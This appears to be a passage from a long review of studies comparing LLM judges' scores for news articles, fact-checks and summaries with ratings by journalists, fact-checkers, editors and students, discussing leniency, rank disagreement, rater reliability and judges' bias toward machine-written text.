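This judge scores articles higher than the fact-checkers do, by an average of 0.34 for relevance, 0.55 for comprehensibility, 0.88 for evidence presentation and 0.96 for importance. Because the gap varies so much, a publisher couldn't get the fact-checkers' scores by subtracting the same figure from every dimension. Subtracting 0.55 would correct comprehensibility on average but leave importance 0.41 too high.

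The result for importance is surprising because the question seems easy. A rater can tell from the article alone whether it explains why the claim is being checked. On the rubric, a 3 means that a reader could infer the reason although the article never states it, and a 4 means that the article gives some justification. The judge scored Vanilla-GPT's articles above 4, while the fact-checkers scored them just below 3. The judge's leniency therefore isn't limited to qualities like accuracy, which have to be checked against outside evidence. The fault in these articles is an omission, and Fox and colleagues' judges of clinical notes often missed omissions too.

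The offsets for relevance are harder to interpret because the judge and the fact-checkers answered different questions. The judge rated only whether the content fits the claim and the verdict. The fact-checkers' score averages their answers on whether the article states the claim clearly, whether it states the verdict clearly, and whether the content supports the verdict. Storm, which was designed for encyclopedia articles, might well discuss a subject thoroughly without saying clearly which claim it is checking. That could lower its score from the fact-checkers but not from the judge, so some of its 0.90 offset may come from the difference in questions. On the other three dimensions, the questions were worded very similarly for both, and the offsets are mostly larger.

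### Where the order of the systems changes

The judge and the fact-checkers in this study also disagreed about which system was best, at least on some dimensions. For evidence presentation, the judge ranked QRAFT first, Storm second and Vanilla-GPT last, while the fact-checkers ranked Vanilla-GPT first, QRAFT second and Storm last. A developer who only wants to know which system is best could ignore a constant offset in scores, but a difference in ranking like this one could change which system they choose.

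Comparing the three systems in pairs on each of the four dimensions gives twelve comparisons. The judge and the fact-checkers preferred the same system in eight of them. Most of this agreement involves QRAFT, which both rated higher in seven of its eight comparisons. Between Storm and Vanilla-GPT, they agreed only on comprehensibility.

The judge compresses scores less consistently here than in ScoreRAG. Its highest and lowest average scores for importance are 0.41 points apart, compared with 0.92 for the fact-checkers. For relevance, the gaps are 0.39 and 0.72, and for comprehensibility, both are 0.66. The judge's gap is wider for evidence presentation, at 0.45 compared with 0.33, but the judge ranks the systems differently from the fact-checkers, so the wider gap is no advantage.

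### Publishability

The fact-checkers, but not the judge, also rated whether each article could be published, on a scale from 1 to 5. A 5 means the article could be published as it is, and a 4 means it could be published after some edits. A 3 means it could serve as a first draft and save some time. A 2 means it offers ideas about structure, but the fact-checker would rather start from scratch, and a 1 means it is of no use.

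| | Judge's average on the four dimensions | Fact-checkers' average on the same four | Publishability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla-GPT | 4.24 | 3.69 | 3.16 |
| Storm | 4.30 | 3.49 | 2.00 |
| QRAFT | 4.64 | 3.96 | 3.25 |
| Expert-written | not scored | 4.43 | 4.83 |

The judge scores Storm slightly higher than Vanilla-GPT, but the fact-checkers rate it more than a point lower on their publishability scale and would rather write the article themselves than use Storm's version. Other automatic measures didn't predict this difference either. For example, Storm scored 0.72 and Vanilla-GPT 0.74 on FactScore, which estimates the share of an article's factual statements that a trusted source supports.

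Even the fact-checkers' own scores on the four dimensions barely show the problem, since they put Storm just 0.2 points behind Vanilla-GPT. The four dimensions leave out something that matters to a professional deciding whether to use a text, and the comments suggest that part of it is conciseness. The fact-checkers complained that Storm and QRAFT, especially Storm, often included details that did not help explain why the claim was true or false, and repeated themselves when several sources contained the same information. A professional would combine such sources into one concise argument and cite them all.

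The researchers had drawn a more favourable conclusion from the judge's scores, writing that QRAFT's simulated editorial review let it clarify the claim without unnecessary details. The review raised the judge's comprehensibility score from 4.15 to 4.77, the largest gain on any dimension. The fact-checkers still found too much detail in the finished version. They rated only that version, so it is unclear whether they would have noticed an improvement.

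The fact-checkers' other main criticism concerns evidence. One QRAFT article addressed the claim that the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere is natural. It reported how much carbon dioxide comes from burning fossil fuels but never explained what this implied about the share in the atmosphere that people had caused. Elsewhere, QRAFT presented as plain fact something that was true only in a particular context. The first fault closely matches the rubric's description of a 3 for evidence presentation, which is given to an article that summarises some of the evidence without showing how it helps to explain the verdict. The fact-checkers, who had helped to write the rubric, gave QRAFT 3.45 on this dimension. The judge was more lenient and gave it 4.56, despite the rubric's precise wording.

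The professional articles show that a dimension can also be a poor measure of quality. The fact-checkers gave them 3.25 for importance, lower than either Storm or QRAFT, but found them nearly ready to publish. They explained that some organisations don't require an article to say why the claim was worth checking. They also disagreed about sources, because some organisations insist on official documents and others accept press reports. A judge that rewards a statement of importance is therefore applying a standard that only some organisations use.

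The fact-checkers then ranked the four articles on each claim. The professional article clearly came first and Storm came last. Most fact-checkers put QRAFT second, while Vanilla-GPT's position varied, with a median of third. They added that a complete draft from QRAFT doesn't save them much time, because they would have to verify every argument against the sources. This is slightly at odds with QRAFT's score of 3.25, since a 3 is supposed to mean that the draft could save time. They may have rated the text alone, but considered the work of checking a machine-written draft when they made the comment.

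### Telling bad text from good

The judge in this study could give low scores. The researchers also had it score three cruder methods. The first pasted together the three sentences from each evidence document that were most similar to the claim. The second used PRIMERA, a summarisation model trained on fact-checking articles. The third adapted JustiLM, a system for writing short justifications of a verdict.

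| Dimension | Pasted sentences | PRIMERA | JustiLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 2.31 | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| Comprehensibility | 1.77 | 1.09 | 1.14 |
| Importance | 1.96 | 1.21 | 1.07 |
| Evidence presentation | 1.60 | 1.15 | 1.05 |

All these averages lie between 1.05 and 2.31, while those for the three stronger systems lie between 4.11 and 4.77. The judge could clearly separate text that fails as an article from text that reads like one, but was much less able to separate a readable article from one that a professional would publish. Storm and QRAFT differ by 0.34 points on the judge's average and by 1.25 on publishability.

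If the test set used to check a judge mixes crude systems with good ones, almost any judge will rank most pairs correctly, and its scores will correlate strongly with human scores. The same judge may do little better than chance when it compares two competent systems, which is the comparison a developer usually needs. The fact-checkers didn't rate the crude methods, so the size of this effect can't be calculated here.

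The researchers did not report the judge's scores for the professional articles, which would have been the most informative test. If Prometheus-2 had given those articles 4.9, its high scores for QRAFT would only reflect leniency, and a simple correction might fix them. If it had given them 4.5, it would be unable to recognise professional work. The judge's average for QRAFT, 4.64, is higher than the 4.43 that the fact-checkers gave the professionals, but much of that difference is due to the fact-checkers' low marks for importance. On the other three dimensions, the professionals' average is 4.82 and the judge's average for QRAFT is 4.68.

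### How far the fact-checkers' averages can be trusted

The fact-checkers' averages seem to rest on about twelve ratings per system, one for each claim. For example, 3.25 is 39 divided by 12, and 4.83 is 58 divided by 12. With so few ratings, small differences mean little. Vanilla-GPT leads QRAFT by 0.17 for evidence presentation, or two points in total over twelve articles, so the two systems would have tied if one fact-checker had rated two QRAFT articles one point higher. Vanilla-GPT's lead over Storm in publishability is much more reliable, because it totals 14 points over the same twelve claims.

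The offsets can be checked similarly by supposing that individual ratings typically differ from their average by about one point. An average of twelve ratings would then have a standard error of about 0.29, so it would often be off by that much by chance. The judge's averages, based on 1,227 claims, would have a standard error of only 0.03. Eight of the twelve offsets are more than twice 0.29, two of them only barely. Vanilla-GPT's −0.10 for relevance is indistinguishable from zero. The general leniency is therefore unlikely to be an accident of sampling, but the offset for any one system on any one dimension could easily be half a point higher or lower.

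This calculation treats every rating as independent, which is optimistic. If the same few people rated all the articles, one strict fact-checker could have lowered the averages for every system.

The claims also differed. Of the judge's 1,227 claims, 987 came from fact-checks published between 2008 and 2021. The other 240 came from the website Snopes and were chosen because they were neither wholly true nor wholly false. The fact-checkers' twelve claims were all about climate, where a good explanation may demand more science, so difficulty may explain some of the fact-checkers' lower scores. The FactScores of Vanilla-GPT and Storm were only 0.02 lower on the ambiguous Snopes claims than on the others. This is slight evidence against a large effect of difficulty, but FactScore measures factual support and may not reflect the faults that fact-checkers notice.

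Both studies could have avoided the problem by having the judge score the professionals' articles separately. Matched designs are feasible even with a large panel. In *Public Service Algorithm*, 27 editors and eight language models rated the same thirty articles, though some editors didn't rate all of them.

In both studies, the judge's scores exceeded the professionals' scores by the most for the system that professionals rated lowest. In ScoreRAG, that system was zero-shot. Among the fact-checking systems, it was Storm, with an average offset of 0.82, compared with 0.69 for QRAFT and 0.55 for Vanilla-GPT. Part of this pattern follows from the arithmetic, because when a judge gives similar scores to every system, the one with the lowest professional score has the largest offset. If a few harsh ratings make that professional score too low, the offset grows by the same amount. Greater leniency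 towards the weakest system would be an important flaw in a judge, and a larger set of professional ratings would show how much of the pattern is real.

### Stronger judges and other kinds of text

Prometheus-2 is a small model from 2024, and much stronger judges now exist. The models that write articles have also improved. They probably make fewer of the faults that older judges missed, but the remaining faults may be harder to find. The gap between the scores given by today's judges and by journalists could therefore be smaller or larger than in these studies.

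The most relevant recent evidence comes from Wilde and colleagues, who tested judges built on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 against a panel of experts that included journalists and fact-checkers. The judges sorted AI answers to questions about politics and current events into categories instead of scoring them from 1 to 5, so the results can't be converted into a point difference between models and professionals on the scale used for ScoreRAG.

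Wilde and colleagues report each judge's agreement with experts as macro F1, where 1 is perfect. For each type of verdict, F1 combines the share of the judge's verdicts that the experts agreed with and the share of the experts' verdicts that the judge matched. Macro F1 is the average across types, so rare verdicts count as much as common ones. The judge for neutrality scored 0.85 on about 160 answers. The judge for source type scored 0.75, and the judge for state-controlled media scored 0.95. The judge for factual claims scored only 0.69, though it could search the web.

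On factual claims, the judge was harsher than the experts. From the published figures, it appears to have rejected roughly a quarter of the claims that the experts had accepted. This may be partly because the experts' rule was to call a claim false only when the evidence clearly contradicted it and to accept it when in doubt. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 of these rejections and found that in 60% of them, the judge was right or the claim was debatable. For example, the judge correctly rejected one answer's claim that all restrictions on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some were still in force.

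Wilde and colleagues' judges are newer than the earlier ones, and their instructions were repeatedly revised to bring their verdicts closer to the experts', with a separate set of examples kept for the final test. ScoreRAG's judge had only a rubric, as far as Lin and Tsai describe it, and Prometheus-2 had general training in scoring. It is therefore unclear how much of the closer agreement on neutrality comes from stronger models and how much from the revised instructions.

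Haldar and colleagues tested two fairly recent open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, without that kind of tuning. They compared the models' scores for summaries of news articles with ratings by three experts in summarisation. Agreement was moderate on 320 summaries, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.48 and 0.64 for coherence, consistency and relevance. Both models gave a 5 for coherence less often than the experts did, so leniency doesn't seem to have been the problem there.

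For fluency, alpha was −0.42 for Gemma 3 and −0.11 for Qwen 3.5, both worse than chance. Haldar and colleagues suspect that their rubric contributed, because it requires text without formatting problems and every summary in the collection is in lower case. A judge that took a point off each summary for missing capitals would disagree with experts who ignored them, even if it judged the sentences well. In *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation* (2026), the judge was likewise stricter than three human annotators on every dimension when it scored explanations of satirical news. The offsets of 0.5 to 1.3 points therefore depend on the judge, rubric and texts, and a newsroom with a different judge would have to measure its own.

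## Do journalists agree among themselves, and does a model match their shared view?

A gap between a model's scores and those of two journalists means little if two other journalists would have given very different scores. The more journalists disagree about an article, the less precisely a model can be checked against their scores. Averaging the scores of many journalists gives a more stable benchmark, but few studies of news have had more than a handful of raters.

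### Twenty-seven editors and thirty articles

The largest panel is in *Public Service Algorithm*, a June 2025 study by Ahmad Mel and Sebastien Noir of the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. They wanted to know whether a model could pick articles worth promoting from a news exchange that receives about 2,000 stories a day. They drew thirty articles at random and had them translated into English. Of the thirty editors they invited from the participating broadcasters, twenty-seven took part, though many rated only some of the articles.

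The editors scored each article on four criteria. Each criterion lists five features, and an article gets a point for each one it has, so scores run from 0 to 5:

- in-depth analysis: sourced facts, essential details, an expert voice, at least two named sources, broader insights
- cross-border relevance: whether the story matters to people across Europe
- diversity: whether it covers under-reported communities and lets them speak
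- forward looking: whether it describes constructive responses to common problems.

These criteria measure public-service value, not quality in general. An excellent report on a bank robbery could score 0 for both diversity and forward looking, and none of the four measures accuracy.

On a typical article, the highest and lowest scores were about two points apart, with outliers beyond that range. The editors agreed most on articles that deserved a 0. Some editors were also stricter overall. One averaged 0.18 for diversity, while another averaged 3.2. They may not have rated the same articles, which could explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it. Command R+, one of the models in the study, averaged 0.54 for diversity, so it would seem slightly more lenient than the first editor and far stricter than the second. By comparison, Lin and Tsai's judge scored articles only about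 one point higher than their two journalists did.

### The reliability of an average

The researchers measured agreement with an intraclass correlation called ICC(2,k). As *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement* explains, it treats each score as the sum of an overall average, an amount for the article, an amount for the rater's strictness or generosity, and a remainder. ICC(2,k) estimates how much of the variation in the panel's average scores comes from real differences between articles, with a value of 1 meaning all of it.

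The formula printed in *Public Service Algorithm* contains a stray extra term, but the researchers calculated their values with a standard software package, so the results should be sound. The usual version appears in *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots’ Responses*, a study of answers to dental patients:

ICC(2,k) = (MSB − MSE) / (MSB + (MSR − MSE) / n)

For n articles scored by k raters, MSB reflects how much the articles' average scores differ, MSR how much the raters' averages differ, and MSE the variation left over. Suppose a strict editor gives three articles 0, 1 and 2, and a lenient one gives them 2, 3 and 4. MSB is 2, MSR is 6 and MSE is 0, so ICC(2,k) is 2 / (2 + 6/3), or 0.5. The two editors' scores correlate perfectly, but the constant gap between them lowers ICC(2,k).

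The study's values range from 0.942 for in-depth analysis to 0.747 for forward looking. By the usual convention, anything above 0.9 is excellent, 0.75 to 0.9 is good, and 0.5 to 0.75 is moderate. However, these figures describe the average of the whole panel, and averaging cancels out much of the disagreement between individuals. The reliability of a single editor follows from the same figures:

ICC(2,1) = ICC(2,k) / (k − (k − 1) × ICC(2,k))

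The single-editor figure depends on the size of the panel. The researchers left out editors who had rated too few articles and did not report how many remained. Their published counts imply about 18 diversity scores per article before those exclusions, so the table below gives the single-editor figure for panels of 10 and 18.

| Criterion | Panel's average (reported) | One editor, if k = 10 | One editor, if k = 18 |
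|---|---|---|---|
| In-depth analysis | 0.942 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Cross-border relevance | 0.891 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Diversity | 0.791 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Forward looking | 0.747 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

A panel's average rating can therefore be reliable even when its members' individual ratings are not. In *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment*, 265 lay players of a rating game had a single-rater ICC of only 0.31 for accuracy, but the ICC of their average rating was 0.99.

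Most comparisons of model judges with journalists use much smaller panels. Two editors like these would have a combined reliability of 0.64 to 0.76 for "in-depth analysis" and 0.25 to 0.37 for "forward looking". Lin and Tsai's journalists rated different qualities on a different scale, so these figures don't apply to them directly, but a result from two people depends a good deal on which two are chosen.

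Reliability also limits how closely any judge can match the panel's average score. Because that average contains some error, even a judge that knew every article's true score would correlate with it only at roughly the square root of the reliability, or about 0.97 for in-depth analysis and 0.86 for forward looking.

### How close the models came to the panel

Eight models, all now old, rated the same thirty articles. They included GPT-4o, two versions of Llama and two of Mistral. Each model gave its reasons before its score. The models' instructions were longer than the editors', because the researchers expected experienced editors to fill in the gaps themselves. For example, only the models were told to give no points for original reporting to articles credited solely to a news agency. Some of the differences between the models' and editors' scores may therefore come from the instructions.

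Whether the models were stricter or more generous than the editors varied by criterion and model. Models tended to score diversity lower than the editors did. Of the editors' diversity scores, 55% were 0, and Llama 3 and Command R+ gave a 0 even more often. The shared zeros are weak evidence of editorial judgment, since it takes little skill to see that an article about a bank robbery isn't about a minority community. Some models also scored forward looking lower than the editors did, and Command R+ averaged 0.14. On cross-border relevance, some models were more generous than the editors and others stricter. On in-depth analysis, the models' scores were mostly close to the editors', although they sometimes overrated short or simple articles.

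The researchers also ranked the articles by the editors' average scores and compared the top five with each model's top five:

| Model | Articles shared with the editors' top five | NDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4 | 0.95 |
| Mistral Nemo | 4 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3 | 0.91 |
| Command R+ | 2 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 0.81 |
| WizardLM-2 | 2 | 0.66 |
| Mistral Large | 2 | 0.51 |

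The paper's lists show that the two best models each picked four of the editors' five articles, an overlap of 0.8. The paper reports 0.75, which is impossible because the overlap between lists of five articles has to be a multiple of 0.2.

NDCG@5 is a ranking score that also accounts for order. The researchers multiplied the editors' average score for each article on a model's list by a weight (1 for first place, then 0.63, 0.5, 0.43 and 0.39), added up the results, and divided by the total for the editors' own list. Command R+ shares only two articles with the editors but scores 0.82 because they are the editors' top two, in the right order. Articles outside the editors' top five also add to the score, so even a random list would score well above 0, and a score of 0.5 is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers don't report what a random list would score.

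Five articles drawn at random from the thirty would include at least two of the editors' choices 18% of the time, at least three 2% of the time, and at least four less than 0.1% of the time. The best models clearly did better than chance, while the three with two matches could have been lucky. The ranking of the models is also uncertain, since only one article separates Qwen from GPT-4o.

The models seem to share some errors. Six of the eight put article 28 in their top five, although the editors did not, and only one picked article 01, which the editors ranked fifth. A vote among the models would repeat such errors. But article 28 may have missed the editors' top five by a tiny margin, in which case its omission would not reflect a clear judgment that it was worse.

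Participating newsrooms are testing the ranking to preselect stories for a public page, according to *The Public Service Algorithm (PSA)*, the Digital News Hub's one-page description of the system. The algorithm scores every article in the hub, and editors can see the reasons for a score and change it. This is useful because the model finds most of the right articles but also selects a few wrong ones.

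### Comparing a model with a single expert

The study doesn't report how many of the panel's top five a typical editor would have picked, so it is hard to tell whether four out of five is better or worse than one professional would do.

Haldar and colleagues made this kind of comparison with their three summarisation experts, comparing each expert with the median of the other two and each model with the median of all three. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha over all 1,600 summaries, with the median of five crowdworkers in the last column.

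| Criterion | One expert (average of three) | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5 | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| Consistency | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.55 | −0.35 |
| Relevance | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.06 |
| Fluency | 0.57 | −0.38 | −0.19 | −0.39 |

The models came almost as close to the experts' shared view as a single expert did on coherence, and closer than a single expert on relevance. A model can come closer because each expert has personal habits that the others don't share, while a model's ratings may be nearer the middle. The comparison slightly favours the models, because they were compared with the median of three experts, which is steadier and so easier to match than the median of two used for each expert.

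A model with an alpha of about 0.5 does as well as an expert on relevance but falls well short on consistency, because the experts agree with one another much more on that criterion.

### Copy-editors agree on passages more than on verdicts

The copy-editors in the study by Shaib and colleagues judged whether texts were "slop", meaning the kind of generic, wordy, inaccurate or irrelevant text that people associate with AI. The three copy-editors each had 15 to 30 years' experience and met for three rounds of discussion to align their methods. They all read the same 45 news articles, from a collection that mixes journalists' articles with generated ones. They first marked each article as slop or not, then highlighted the faulty passages and labelled the faults.

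The editors called about a third of the articles slop, but often disagreed about which ones. For the three pairs of editors, kappa on this verdict was −0.15, 0.06 and 0.29, and AC1 was 0.12, 0.28 and 0.42. They agreed much more on where the faults were. The pair with a kappa of −0.15 had the greatest overlap in the passages they highlighted, at 80%, so these two editors objected to much the same text but disagreed on whether it made the article slop.

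Agreement varied widely by type of fault. Besides the high figure for factuality and the low one for tone, AC1 in the news articles was 0.67 for bias, 0.51 for structure (repetition and formulaic writing) and 0.22 for relevance. The factuality figure is high partly because the editors seldom used that label, so they agreed on the many articles where none of them saw an error.

The editors also worked differently. One highlighted an average of 12.6 passages per article, and another 3.7. One tended to call an article slop when its information was thin, irrelevant, wrong or biased. Only wordiness clearly predicted another editor's verdict, and no single fault clearly predicted the third's. After discussing these differences, the editors attributed them to editing style. Fact-checkers from different organisations had similarly disagreed over which sources an article may use.

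A single overall verdict is therefore a poor target for a judge, at least with so few editors, and faults in specific passages are a better one. The number of highlighted passages in a news article correlated at 0.70 with the slop verdict, so the passages contain much of the information in the verdict, and they also show an editor what to fix.

### Three models with the copy-editors' guide

Shaib and colleagues gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini the same guide that the copy-editors had used. GPT-5 labelled 8% of the texts as slop, DeepSeek-V3 3% and o3-mini 7%, while the copy-editors labelled about 34% as slop. These figures cover both the news articles and the short answers to questions. The copy-editors agreed with 38% of GPT-5's slop labels, hardly more than the 34% that random labelling would achieve.

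Kappa between the models and the copy-editors was close to 0, but the copy-editors' kappas with each other on the same mix of texts were between −0.12 and 0.11, so no judge could have agreed closely with all of them. The difference in how often the models and the copy-editors found slop is better evidence against the models, because disagreement over which texts are slop can't explain why the models hardly ever found any.

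The copy-editors had agreed more about which passages were faulty, but the models did no better at finding them. GPT-5 highlighted only 11 or 12% of the text that the copy-editors had highlighted, and most of its highlights were in text they had left unmarked. Providing up to five worked examples made little difference. A much smaller Qwen model, with 7 billion parameters, which the researchers had trained for the task, found 30% of the copy-editors' highlighted text, and 32% of the text it highlighted matched theirs. This suggests that GPT-5's problem was not mainly a lack of capability. The trained model's overlap with the copy-editors was still far below their overlap with each other, although the researchers calculated the latter by paragraph, which may make it look higher.

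The models also flagged different faults from the copy-editors. In explaining its choices, o3-mini mostly cited too many words for too little information. It seldom mentioned relevance, coherence or tone, which the copy-editors often marked.

Asking about one fault at a time seems to have made GPT-5 much harsher. In the detailed results, it found bias in 91% of the news articles, compared with 14% for the copy-editors, and factual problems in 73%, compared with 23%. These results are hard to reconcile with the main text of the paper, which says GPT-5 highlighted something in 80% of articles and the copy-editors in 82%. The similar totals are also weak evidence that they agree, because chance alone would produce most of the agreement. If the detailed results are right, the same model can be far more lenient than professionals when asked for a verdict but far stricter when asked about a particular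 fault.

### When students or crowdworkers set the standard

People who are not working journalists can judge news by a different standard. Baptista, Rivas-de-Roca and colleagues (2025), in *Human-made news vs AI-generated news*, surveyed 444 journalism students, 345 in Spain and 99 in Portugal. Each student read four news stories by journalists and four by ChatGPT about the same events, which involved a celebrity, a crime, an accident and a cultural topic. All the stories had the same layout, with invented newspaper names and no bylines, and nobody told the students that ChatGPT had written half of them.

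On a seven-point scale, the students gave ChatGPT's stories 4.85 on average and the journalists' stories 4.30. ChatGPT scored higher on all four topics and on all seven questions about quality, including these:

| Question | Journalists | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to read | 4.77 | 5.13 |
| Consistent and accurate presentation of facts | 4.16 | 4.87 |
| Headline reflects the story | 4.30 | 4.95 |
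| Appropriate and balanced use of sources | 4.08 | 4.59 |
| Clear and precise language | 4.64 | 4.83 |

When scoring facts and sources, the students could rate only how factual and well sourced ChatGPT's stories looked, because they had no means of checking them. The researchers gave ChatGPT only a few keywords answering who, what, where, when, why and how. For one story, they supplied a man aged 40, a Portuguese town, a work accident, a forklift and Friday. ChatGPT had interviewed nobody and read no documents about the accident, but its headline placed it at a company in the cork industry, a detail that was not in the prompt.

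The journalists' stories were also a weak sample of journalism. They came from two sensationalist outlets, *Correio da Manhã* and *OKdiario*, which Baptista and colleagues chose because they assumed AI could easily replace such work. Each country had only one story per topic, so even with many students, the study gives little evidence about how other stories would fare. The researchers also conclude that students struggle to recognise generated news, but the survey didn't ask students to identify it.

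Still, if a judge rated these ChatGPT stories above the journalists' stories, its ratings would match those of 444 journalism students. A similar preference in the QRAFT study would conflict with the judgment of the fact-checkers, who clearly preferred the professional articles. The two studies used very different articles, so the difference in results may not be due entirely to the raters.

Haldar and colleagues' summaries isolate the effect of the raters better, because experts and crowdworkers scored the same texts under the same instructions. The crowdworkers' median scores had almost no agreement with the experts' on coherence and relevance, and less than chance agreement on the other two criteria. Both models were much closer to the experts on everything except fluency. The crowdworkers did agree fairly well with each other, with an alpha of 0.49 compared with 0.41 for the experts'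 first round, so choosing raters by initial agreement alone would have favored the crowdworkers. The experts' alpha rose to 0.71 after a second round in which they corrected their ratings.

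## Do models and people prefer the same article?

Pairwise comparison removes the offset, because adding a point to every article's score does not change which one wins. The editors' top-five lists also showed that a model can rank many articles the way professionals do. But models and people still disagree when the offset is removed. In the most direct test on full news articles, the best model judge chose the same article as people 72% of the time, while chance would give 50%.

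### The NewsAgent test

*Benchmarking Agentic Newswriting via Journalistic Workflows* introduces NewsAgent, a benchmark in which models research and write news stories. The researchers built it from 6,237 BBC and Associated Press articles from June and early July 2025. They split each article into firsthand material, such as quotes and descriptions of the event, and background. A model receives the headline, the date and the firsthand material. It then searches an archive for background, adds what it selects to a draft, and turns the draft into an article. GPT-4 compares the result with another article on the same event.

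To check whether GPT-4 was a good judge, the researchers sampled 100 events and collected three articles on each: the original, one by GPT-4o and one by GPT-4o mini. That makes 300 pairs. Two annotators read every pair without knowing who had written which article, and chose the better one overall. The paper does not describe the annotators as journalists. The researchers dropped the 17 pairs on which the annotators disagreed or saw a tie. On the other 283, the judges chose the same article as the annotators this often:

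| Judge | Asked once for the better article | Asked about six dimensions first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 53% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% | 69% |

With the longer prompt, the judge picks a winner on factual consistency, logical consistency, importance, readability, objectivity and journalistic style, and then picks an overall winner. It may call a tie on a dimension but not overall.

A judge guessing at random on 283 pairs would usually score between 44% and 56%, so GPT-4's 53% is no better than guessing. Its 72% is clearly better, but corresponds to a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of only 0.44.

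The longer prompt may have helped because it has the model write six comparisons before giving an overall verdict. The short prompt has the model name the winner first, so the reason it gives afterward cannot influence the choice. It may also have helped that the six dimensions resemble the qualities the annotators were told to consider, while the short prompt lists none. The researchers did not test these explanations separately. Outside news, *Style Over Substance* (2023) likewise found that GPT-4 evaluated answers better when it assessed each quality independently, especially factual accuracy.

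The two annotators chose the same winner in 283 of 300 pairs (94%), agreeing with each other much more often than either judge agreed with them. That is surprisingly high, given how often experienced copy-editors disagreed about which articles were slop. Most pairs may have had an obvious winner, in which case 72% is a poor result. Alternatively, both annotators may have relied on the same conspicuous cue, such as length. A judge could then match their choices easily, but those choices would be a weak standard of quality.

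### Why human-written articles did not come first

In NewsAgent's main results, model-written articles had higher win rates than human-written ones. Qwen3-32B, the strongest open model tested, did particularly well on journalistic style and importance, and GPT-4o did best on readability. The human-written articles were competitive on factual consistency and objectivity, where the judge often returned a tie.

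Random mistakes by the judge would not explain this ranking. Suppose people prefer one system's articles to another's 80% of the time, and the judge picks the wrong article in 28% of pairs, whichever system wrote it. The judge will then prefer the first system in

0.72 × 80% + 0.28 × 20% = 63%

of pairs. The lead shrinks, so pairwise comparison still suffers from a kind of compression, but the better system stays ahead. If the human-written articles did not come first, then either people would also have put some of the machine-written ones ahead, or the judge's mistakes favoured the machines.

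The researchers do not report how often the annotators preferred the human-written article, although 200 of the 300 validation pairs compared a human-written article with a machine-written one. They report only the overall rate of agreement. The machine-written articles in the validation pairs came from just two OpenAI models. The researchers also validated only the judge's overall verdict, not its separate verdicts on journalistic style and importance, which account for much of Qwen's success.

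### The Liverpool transfer story

The researchers print one pair in full to show how an article can do well with different material from the original. Both articles report that Liverpool have signed the midfielder Kirsty Maclean from Rangers. The BBC's version is about 170 words and Qwen's is about 260. The researchers describe the BBC's as concise and factual, and say that Qwen's uses broader background to make the narrative more continuous. They do not give GPT-4's verdict on this pair, but these features went with high ratings for style and importance across the benchmark.

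A sports editor might see the difference another way. The BBC reports that Maclean is Liverpool's first signing of the summer, has ten Scotland caps, and helped Rangers win a league title in 2022 and cup doubles in the past two seasons. Qwen's article leaves out the trophies and gives the ten caps as "multiple caps". It adds that the transfer is a significant move for player and club, that Maclean has "technical flair", and that Liverpool are strengthening their squad "as Scottish teams navigate strategic reinforcements", although Liverpool is an English club. Some of the added text is real context, such as a mention of a guide to the Scottish transfer window, but much of it is unattributed comment that an editor would cut.

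NewsAgent lets models remove material from a draft as well as add it, but none of the five models ever removed any. If the judge counts every extra sentence as useful context, it will favor these uncut drafts.

### Do judges favour machine-written text?

In *G-Eval*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) built a GPT-4 judge whose scores for summaries had a Spearman correlation of 0.514 with human scores, well above that of any earlier method. Based on a preliminary analysis, they also warned that such judges might be biased towards text from language models.

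Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, tested nine models as judges, including Mistral 7B, GPT-4o mini, and versions of Gemma 3 and Llama 3. The models with published sizes are small, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The test used 286 news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* and 276 articles from WikiSum, another collection for testing summaries. Each article had a human-written summary of 95 to 105 words. Five of the models wrote competing summaries, with instructions to use 100 words, so that length would matter less. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and a choice counted only if the judge made it both times.

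Each of the nine judges rarely chose the human-written summary. Eight preferred the machine's summary more strongly when it shared less wording with the human one. When the wording was similar, the judges tended to choose by position, so their choices changed when the order was reversed. Mistral, for example, chose the machine's summary less than a quarter of the time once the overlap passed 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The judges preferred even the summaries by Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model in the study, to the human ones.

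Fang and colleagues suggest one of several possible causes, that language models share a stylistic marker other models respond to. But summaries that share little wording may also report different facts, so the judges could be preferring the content. Fang and colleagues also did not ask people which summaries they preferred. The study therefore shows that small judge models prefer machine-written summaries, but it does not establish that this preference is wrong.

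Whether they are wrong depends partly on the human text. Barnes, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Summarization Metrics for Spanish and Basque*, collected 2,040 summaries of 90 news articles, half from the Basque newspaper *Berria* and half from *El País*. Linguists and engineers with experience of rating summaries scored them from 1 to 5 on five dimensions. The averages were:

| Summary | Basque | Spanish |
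|---|---|---|
| Written by a person for the study | 4.75 | 4.68 |
| The newspaper's own subheading | 4.16 | 4.14 |
| GPT-4o | 4.27 | 4.52 |
| Average of five language models | 3.89 | 4.34 |

People rated the purpose-written summaries above every model's, but they rated GPT-4o's above the newspapers' subheadings, mainly because a subheading leaves out so much of the story. A judge that prefers GPT-4o would therefore agree with these raters only when the alternative is a subheading. Many news-summary datasets, including the CNN and *Daily Mail* one, use text that the publisher printed with the article as the human summary. Fang and colleagues' human summaries were about 100 words long, so they probably left out less than a typical subheading does, but they weren't written to compete with other summaries.

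The purpose-written summaries had their own advantage because the raters wrote them and knew the scoring guidelines well, while the models received only short general prompts.

### Finding the worst texts

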